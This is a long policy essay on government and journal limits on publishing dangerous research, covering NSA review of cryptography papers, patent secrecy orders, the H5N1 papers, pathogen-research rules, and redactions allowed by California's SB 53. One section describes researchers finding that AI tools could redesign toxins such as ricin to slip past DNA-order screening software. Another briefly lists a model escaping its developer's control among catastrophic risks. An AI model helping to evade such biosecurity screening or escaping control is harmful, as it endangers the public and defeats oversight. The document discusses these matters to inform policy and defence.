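EPA could keep accident plans off the internet because companies had to file them with the government. Academics who study cryptography, the mathematics of codes, have no such filing requirement. They publish because scientists normally do, and the First Amendment generally protects them. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones, began seeking a danger exception to that openness. It mostly failed, and by 1982 it had a voluntary review system for authors.

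### The 1977 letter and the secrecy orders

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, scheduled a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption methods. It then received a letter warning that the presentations could expose it and the speakers to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The letter's writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the institute went ahead anyway. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally, and the government took no action.

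A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, so the letter is poor evidence of what the NSA wanted, but it shows that a vague law can frighten people even if no official invokes it. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, conceded that one could read the export rules as requiring government review before scholars published in the United States. The State Department issued a clarification in 1980.

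In 1978, the government used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to restrict two encryption inventions. The act lets a defense agency have the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office told Davida that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents. It did not say why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. A group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai also received an order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order that October.

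Inman explained both orders in an interview with the journal *Science*, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes at length in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). He called Davida's order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it although the material was already in the open literature, and the agency had no procedure for challenging them. Inman then set up a higher-level committee to review every such request. Its members disagreed about the Seattle scrambler, and he approved that order himself, because in cases of uncertainty "we should err on the side of national security." Today's executive order on classification tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

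Inman also argued that the orders did not threaten academic freedom, because an inventor who wants a patent wants to profit from an idea rather than share it. The committee answered that Goodyear had just applied for patents on a way to destroy toxic chemicals and planned to give them to the public. But Inman was right that Davida could have published in a journal without risking a secrecy order, because the NSA could silence people who applied for patents but not people who submitted papers to journals.

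### Inman's case for limits

Inman wanted to close that gap. He gave the first press interview by an NSA director, and *Science* reported that he would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify any American's work on nuclear secrets. In a public speech in January 1979, he argued that the NSA can read foreign messages only while foreign governments use codes it can break, and that those governments will switch to better codes if American scholars publish ways to break the current ones. He said published research could also undermine the devices that protect American secrets. Wallerstein adds that such devices are slow to replace. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030.

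This was a serious argument, but the agency making it had a stake in the outcome. Research that makes a foreign ministry's messages harder to read also protects a bank's messages, and American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications. Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could therefore damage national security. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, recommended minimizing the existing restraints on private companies' exports and patents.

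Inman also said he could not detail his evidence "without exposing matters that must remain secret," which left his audience in much the same position as a judge with a vague affidavit. He did say that any limit on publication within the United States should be narrow and that halting private research would be "a disservice to everyone." Congress never gave him the power he wanted.

The NSA could also influence publication through research grants. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, had agreed in 1977 to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but it would disregard objections given without reasons. In his 1979 speech Inman said the agency commented only on technical merit. In the summer of 1980, however, he wrote to the foundation that openly publishing the probable results of two proposals would seriously harm national security.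 The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method. Inman suggested that the two researchers talk to the NSA about funding.

Adleman refused the agency's money because he worried that it might try to classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected. The foundation paid for both projects, but Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while they were reviewed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rivest's employer, objected to those terms and negotiated different wording. In less than two years, and without a new law, the NSA had gone from judging the quality of proposals to judging their danger, although it gained only a possible two-month delay.

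### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, for review before publication. It rejected the idea partly because it could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had no security clearances and did not ask for them.

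In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or do what the NSA asked.

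Davida, a member, wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about actual systems, and that a voluntary system could be a first step toward a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures and had concerns about two of them. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction but does not say whether the authors changed anything, so at most two papers were altered. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so 46 was a substantial share. Still, authors with the most sensitive results may have been least willing to submit them.

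The low number of objections also fits the NSA's situation. Because the agency could only make requests, it had good reason to save them for papers that mattered, and it had to explain them where it could. The NSA was not entirely satisfied, because a journal could be processing a paper while the agency was still reading it, and it feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

Wallerstein doubted the system would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one agency that understood their work. That was not true of biology, for example, when governments later tried to review papers in that field.

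### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Wallerstein's account is an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the report of a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that open science was strengthening the Soviet military. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but concluded that universities and scientific publications had supplied very little of it.

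The panel wanted most university research to be free of restrictions and the clearly dangerous part to be classified. Between these it left a narrow gray area, in which the government could impose milder limits if four conditions held:

- The technology was moving quickly from basic science to use.
- It had direct military applications.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
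- The United States was the only source, or other countries that had it guarded it equally well.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, set a simpler rule for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Officials who are worried about a paper therefore have to show that it meets the standard for classification or leave it alone. They cannot invent a milder label for it, which prevents one easy form of displacement. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, while EPA was removing chemical plants' plans from the internet.

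NSDD-189 has large gaps, however. It does not cover research that companies pay for and keep to themselves. It also makes an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, so export controls and the Invention Secrecy Act both remained in force.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act sets a lower standard for secrecy than the classification order does. An agency head need only be of the opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security." In 1980 the House committee found that nobody could overrule that opinion. The Patent Office had to impose a secrecy order when a defense agency asked for one and could not lift it until the agency agreed. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders,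 and ten of the claims had been denied.

Secrecy orders also outlasted the secrets they protected. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the order on the manufacturer's patent application stayed in force until February 1975. For 27 years, the emergency that President Truman declared during the Korean War let agencies keep orders in effect without reconsidering them. That ended in 1979, but agencies renew most orders year after year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

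The number of invention secrecy orders in effect rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then fell and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives more recent figures from the Patent Office.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 132 | 28 | 5,784 |
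| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

The running total of secrecy orders is a poor measure of how eager officials are to impose them, because it grows whenever officials lift fewer orders than they add. From 2020 to 2024 they imposed 674 and lifted 81. The total rose even in 2020, when they imposed only 45. In 2024, however, new orders nearly tripled from the year before, while patent applications did not. Agencies may have become stricter or received more inventions with military uses. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government does not release its criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out about the 2018 figures.

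Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), so the totals overstate the intrusion. But 39 of the 132 new orders in 2017 applied to private inventors. The NSA requested only two of the new orders in 2024 and none in the previous four years, while the Navy and the Air Force requested 281 in 2024.

### The pause in AI companies' research

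The question of who may publish cryptography research returned in 2026, when AI systems began to find weaknesses that people had missed. At first, AI companies decided for themselves what to publish. In July, Anthropic described two new attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and said that neither affected any system in use. It published more findings on November 30. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judged that these too posed no practical threat to today's systems.

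Other findings stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. On December 2 the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

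In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and said that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines." They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention a pause in research.

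VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, and that it is unclear whether all of them agreed. A Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all paused at the NSA's request. One source dates Anthropic's pause to October, and both say that Google's research nearly stopped in November. If the sources are right, Anthropic and OpenAI had already stopped the work when they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

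The NSA is considering much more than a pause, according to the same sources. It may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses with commercial models, and demand to see any significant findings first. The study group rejected compulsory submission in 1981. Seeing findings first would remove the NSA's old worry that a major paper would reach a journal before the agency had finished reading it. NSDD-189 would help the companies little because they pay for the research themselves. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

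Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called encryption a special case and said the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when." Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use and people need time to fix them, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and because no one can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she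 has an interest in the field's growth, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

Her distinction also limits how long secrecy is justified, since the reason for withholding a weakness fades as people replace the systems that have it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If rivals could repeat the discoveries that soon, secrecy might not last until the companies finished, and a long pause would mostly delay the people looking for the next weakness.

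It is harder to say who should decide when the danger has passed. The NSA knows the subject better than any other agency, but it also breaks codes and could benefit from a weakness that stays unrepaired. In December it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against the suspicion that it would stay quiet for its own benefit. The companies have interests of their own. Publishing their methods could plainly help an attacker. Publishing an exact timeline would help much less, though it might show a rival how much work the discoveries took. It would also show how long the companies and the government knew about the weaknesses before telling anyone.

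One of Reuters' sources said that non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

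## The bird flu papers of 2011 and later limits on publishing biology

In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines for papers that could help someone cause harm. An editor could ask the authors for changes, or refuse the paper, if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits." Someone had mailed anthrax to politicians and news organizations in 2001, and scientists feared the government would impose harsher controls if they did nothing themselves (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*).

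No law requires biologists to publish, but journals expect a paper to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. The editors' statement added a danger exception to that rule and left each editor to apply it.

In 2005, the US health department asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish a paper in the Academy's journal by two Stanford researchers, who had modeled how terrorists could poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* lists it among several worrying papers from those years. The Academy delayed the paper, met with officials and then published it in full. Its president, Bruce Alberts, argued that terrorists could already find the important facts online and that open analysis would help the country protect its food. The department could only make a request, as the NSA could with cryptographers'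 manuscripts.

The same year, the government swore in the members of a new advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). One of its first tasks was to review two papers on reconstructing the influenza virus that killed millions of people in 1918. The board recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, who later chaired it, came to regret that its members had not had more time to think.

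### Two papers and a plan for vetted readers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but has killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. In *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, Tu reports 602 confirmed cases by the spring of 2012. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the virologist Peter Palese thought the true death rate was lower because nobody counts infections without symptoms, while other researchers defended the official figure. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, but health officials worried that it might evolve to do so.

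In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects to learn whether wild bird flu could start a pandemic. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

Copies reached members of the NSABB that October. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes more than five weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls. The board then advised the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials, and it announced this advice in December. It had never recommended such a restriction before and had no legal power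 to enforce one.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction and called it a slippery slope. He changed his mind because he thought the experiments were too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, another member, supported the research but pointed out that nobody could take the details back after publication.

The health department accepted the advice, but officials never found a workable way to decide who would receive the full papers. Hundreds of scientists in many countries could claim a legitimate need, and nobody had clear authority to judge their claims. The editors of both journals told officials they did not know how to send the papers only to those scientists.

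The board's proposal also faced legal obstacles. NSDD-189 rules out a middle course between classification and openness, which is what the board had proposed. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in open laboratories. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. A foreign health ministry that received the full paper might have had to give it to anyone who asked.

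Selective access also threatened a 2011 agreement between countries to share flu samples and information, which had taken years to negotiate. Poultry farmers in countries such as Indonesia had suffered heavy losses from H5N1, and the American plan to redact the research sounded to officials there like a plan to keep it from them.

Tu doubts that vetting would have stopped the most dangerous readers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and he had spent decades studying anthrax in government laboratories and would presumably have qualified for access. This is a good objection to relying on vetting alone. But vetting would still keep out people without his training or position, and Casadevall worried that the experiments were easy enough for others to repeat.

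A more practical objection was that the information had already spread. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and scientists outside the two laboratories knew the methods. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wanted such research stopped altogether, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile."

### The reversal in March 2012

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a closed meeting in Geneva, where the two scientists argued that their findings would help people monitor wild viruses and develop vaccines. They also explained that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. The participants, most of them flu researchers, favored full publication. According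 to a workshop summary from the National Academies, the WHO wanted the journals to wait until biosecurity and communication issues had been addressed.

NIH asked the board to reconsider, and the board met on March 29 and 30. Members read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard Collins explain the obstacles to selective access. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

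By the time of the vote, the board's members could choose only between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so the result does not show that they had come to regard the details as harmless. Keim said even the 12 who favored publishing Fouchier's paper were uneasy, and he and several others would still have preferred controlled access. David Relman, who voted no, said he had seen no new data to make him less worried about Fouchier's virus.

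Osterholm complained that NIH had arranged one-sided presentations, which the board's director at NIH denied. Critics also noted that NIH ran the board, funded many of its members and had paid for the experiments. Michael Imperiale, a member who favored publication, admitted that he had thought about displeasing his funder, but said he had followed his conscience. In most of the cases so far, the officials deciding what to withhold had reasons to prefer secrecy, but NIH had a reason to prefer publication, because withholding the papers would have suggested that it should not have funded the experiments.

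Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. In early April, Dutch officials told him that publishing without an export license would be a crime, punishable by up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Dutch export law covers knowledge as well as goods. It normally exempts fundamental research, but the officials decided not to apply the exemption. They also barred him from discussing the work with foreigners. Fouchier first said he would ignore the demand, then applied for a license and got it. The Dutch government had used an export law to require prior approval of a biology paper.

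### How often journals withheld anything

If the journals' danger exception had expanded, editors should have flagged, changed or refused more papers over time. The available counts are very low. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review after adopting the 2003 guidelines. The publisher of *Nature* identified 28 papers with potential for misuse among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and refused none for that reason.

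The H5N1 dispute did not change this pattern much. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) found that the American Society for Microbiology had never rejected or redacted a manuscript because of possible misuse. The society screens submissions for worrying keywords, asks reviewers about them and sends difficult cases to a committee that may include members of the NSABB. Disputes over research on another bird flu strain, H7N1, and on the synthesis of horsepox virus also ended in publication, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

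A survey of 127 chief editors found none who had refused a paper on security grounds alone. But Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, recalls an editor who told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected two, one on detecting smallpox and one modeling anthrax attacks. A single editor's refusal protects little when authors can submit elsewhere. The smallpox researchers refused to change their paper to her satisfaction, and another journal published it.

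In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence. Existing antitoxins did not work against the toxin, and the authors themselves had raised the danger. The journal waived its rule that authors must make such sequences available. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (2013) that they knew of no earlier life-sciences paper being redacted for security reasons.

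Low counts of flagged papers could mean that few papers are dangerous, or that journals do not look hard for them. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of life-science journals in which only 7.7 percent of the 155 that replied had a written policy on such papers, and 5.8 percent had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use," which biologists apply to research that could serve both good and harmful ends. Rappert adds that the United States spent billions of dollars on defense against biological weapons after 2001, much of it on the kind of work that should raise concern. That makes the small number of flagged papers more surprising.

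The journals' restraint is also a weak test of whether danger exceptions expand, because editors had little motive to expand this one. They want to publish important papers, and withholding details makes a paper less useful to other scientists. Critics of openness could reply that wanting to publish also leads editors to miss real dangers. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* argues that security reviews rarely lead to rejection and proposes making the use of data traceable instead.

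### From restricting papers to restricting experiments

The government responded to the H5N1 dispute mainly by regulating experiments. It released a new policy on March 29, 2012, while the board was reconsidering the two papers. Its supporters thought it fairer to raise concerns before scientists had spent years on a project. Early review can also prevent a virus from escaping a laboratory, which redacting a paper cannot.

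Epstein (2025) traces these policies up to 2024 in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The policies all apply mainly to federally funded research.

| Policy | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins | Agencies weigh the risks and may refuse funds |
| September 2014 | The same experiments | Universities and other institutions must also review them |
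| October 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious | Funding stops until the government adopts a new policy |
| 2017 | Creating or using enhanced viruses and microbes that could cause a pandemic | A department must review the project before funding it |
| 2024 | A broader version of the 2012 and 2017 categories | Institutions and agencies review projects under a single policy |
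| July 2026 | Seven kinds of result from work on any harmful biological agent, if it could seriously damage society | Federal funding is prohibited |

The government stopped funding in October 2014 after accidents at its own laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactivated. Those accidents did not involve publication, so fear of what readers might learn explains only part of the growth in the table.

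But the policies' wording on publication changed. In 2013 the health department would fund certain H5N1 experiments only if it expected the researchers to share the results broadly. By 2017, under White House guidance, results were to be "responsibly communicated," which allows restraint but doesn't require it. Epstein explains that broad sharing could sometimes increase the risk of misuse.

The health department examined only four projects under the 2017 review in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research was escaping review.

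The 2024 policy was meant to fix some of these problems. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he was disappointed by how little the government would tell the public about risky projects. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

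The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that could do serious damage to society and that makes a biological agent more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, or has one of four other results, such as recreating an extinct pathogen. A project like the 1918 reconstruction would therefore probably be ineligible today. An independent body must review borderline projects. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

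The policy is much less strict about papers. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on borderline research, but it does not require them to do so or to withhold anything. The government can still influence publication through the terms of a grant. Researchers with a borderline project must submit a plan for reducing its risks, which can include warning journals before submitting a paper and managing how the researchers share information. Reviewers can also consider an "information hazard" as a harm, so the knowledge an experiment would produce can count against funding it. If the agency then refuses the money, the paper may never be written, and that loss would not appear in a count of rejected manuscripts.

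The policy also has its own danger exception. In 2022 Congress called for more public information about this research, as long as the information did not compromise national security, the safety and security of the research or sensitive personal information. The new review body must report on its recommendations every year but leave out anything that "might compromise" those interests, as well as confidential business information and intellectual property. This exception covers more kinds of information than the one Congress described and applies when harm is less certain. FOIA already lets agencies withhold trade secrets, so the practical difference may be small.

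According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thought the policy could be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive," depending on how agencies apply it. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and is treatable. Those suspensions support the complaint that the rules reach too far. But the policy allows the development of essential medical products and instructs reviewers to weigh that benefit against the risks. Agencies have until January 2027 to finish putting it into effect.

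### A tiered system that did operate

The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology. Decisions about publication still matter for such research. Before the policy appeared, a group of researchers had found a way to publish a sensitive computational study without releasing all of its data.

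Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Researchers at Microsoft and other organizations found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that the software no longer detected them. In their tests, programs from four developers missed hundreds of potentially dangerous designs. After the developers updated the programs, each missed only a few percent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

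The researchers began the project confidentially in late 2023 and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes. They consulted government agencies and biosecurity organizations about what to publish. Some advisers wanted full openness so that other researchers could check and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold more. *Science* published the article on October 2, 2025, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, took charge of the sensitive material.

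Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how this tiered access works. IBBIS sorts the data and code into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want the restricted data apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

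The article is public, so anyone can learn that the screening software failed, how the researchers tested it and how much the updates helped. The public does not get the redesigned sequences. This division is useful because it withholds what would help an attacker without hiding a failure that would embarrass the software's developers.

The arrangement avoided several of the problems that defeated the H5N1 plan. The authors designed it themselves, with the journal's agreement, and had about two years to prepare. In 2012, the board was trying to restrict two finished papers that their authors wanted to publish in full. A private nonprofit holds the data, so a FOIA request to a government agency would not ordinarily reach it. The sensitive details were also easier to separate from the rest. Health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild H5N1 needed to know the mutations, but most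 readers of the *Science* article can understand the weakness in DNA screening without seeing the sequences that exploited it.

Critics of restriction can object that outsiders cannot fully check a result without the data, and that approved readers who have promised secrecy will find it harder to explain an error they find. The researchers answer that approved scientists can repeat and extend the work. That is better than no independent check, but it makes the committee's choices important, and Microsoft's account doesn't include how many people the committee has approved or refused. Critics of openness can raise Tu's point that a dangerous insider might pass the vetting. IBBIS would at least know who had received the data, which provides some of the traceability that journals lack.

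IBBIS can also release material when the risk subsides. Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the program running indefinitely, and if IBBIS closes, another trusted organization is to take over. But nobody outside the arrangement can force a release, so the restrictions could outlast the danger, as some patent secrecy orders did.

*Science* has accepted this approach for one article, and Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes a similar system for the AI tools themselves, with checks that depend on each tool's risk. A committee that can review each request for one dataset might struggle to review everyone who wants to use a popular tool.

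## Redactions in AI companies' safety reports

Under California's SB 53, an AI developer can remove a passage from a safety report without anyone's agreement. The state can challenge the redaction afterward, but no official is required to review it. By contrast, the researchers who withheld redesigned protein sequences from their 2025 article consulted government agencies first, and *Science* agreed to the arrangement.

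### What SB 53 lets a developer remove

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

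The developer may redact whatever is "necessary" to obey other laws or to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. It must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The misuse exception lets developers redact passages to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, a commercial interest, under the same conditions. A developer that cannot plausibly call a passage dangerous may still be able to call it a trade secret, so if a legislature narrowed only the misuse exception, developers might redact the same passages as trade secrets.

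SB 53 sets a demanding standard by requiring redactions to be "necessary", but it assigns nobody to check them routinely. Unlike FOIA requesters, readers of an AI safety report cannot challenge a redaction in court. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers of frontier models, which must publish shorter reports and may also redact them.

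It is also unclear whether an unnecessary redaction would lead to a penalty. The law penalizes a large developer for failing to publish "a compliant document." A document with unjustified gaps arguably does not comply, but a court would have to decide that. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation, and it should still exist because of the five-year rule, but he would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

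An employee could supply that reason, since some staff know what the full text contains. If an employee who works on safety incidents tells the attorney general about a suspected violation, SB 53 forbids the developer to punish them. Legislators removed contractors from this protection while amending the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

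The committee lists several other concessions to the bill's opponents, including dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law's provisions on accountability and governance as "vague," partly because the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and created a regulator, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so legislators may not have been able to pass anything stronger.

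### Incident reports that the public cannot request

SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. They must report an incident within 15 days, but if it puts people in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

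SB 53 exempts all of these documents, along with employees' reports of wrongdoing, from California's public-records law as whole categories. The legislature explained that publishing them could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident. In some cases it surely would, but an official can withhold any of them without showing that it contains anything dangerous, and does not have to release the harmless parts. In this respect the exemption resembles the secrecy statutes that federal agencies use under FOIA's Exemption 3.

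This exception grew before anyone had used it. The bill originally required developers to publish their assessments of internal risks, but legislators made the assessments confidential in response to opposition. Outsiders also know least about the models that a company uses only internally.

The public will get an annual summary instead. From January 2027, the office must report anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only a few companies train models this large, so the office may struggle to describe an incident in detail without revealing which company was involved.

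### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law than California's SB 53. The version that the legislature sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 covered developers that spent over $100 million on computing power and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the amended act covers developers with revenue above $500 million and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The amendments brought the act so close to SB 53 that developers will probably try to publish the same redacted framework in both states.

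Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, restoring the audits that California dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. An auditor who reads the unredacted framework could tell the public whether each redaction was necessary without revealing what it covers. How much the audits reveal about redactions will depend on what auditors may read and how much of their findings becomes public.

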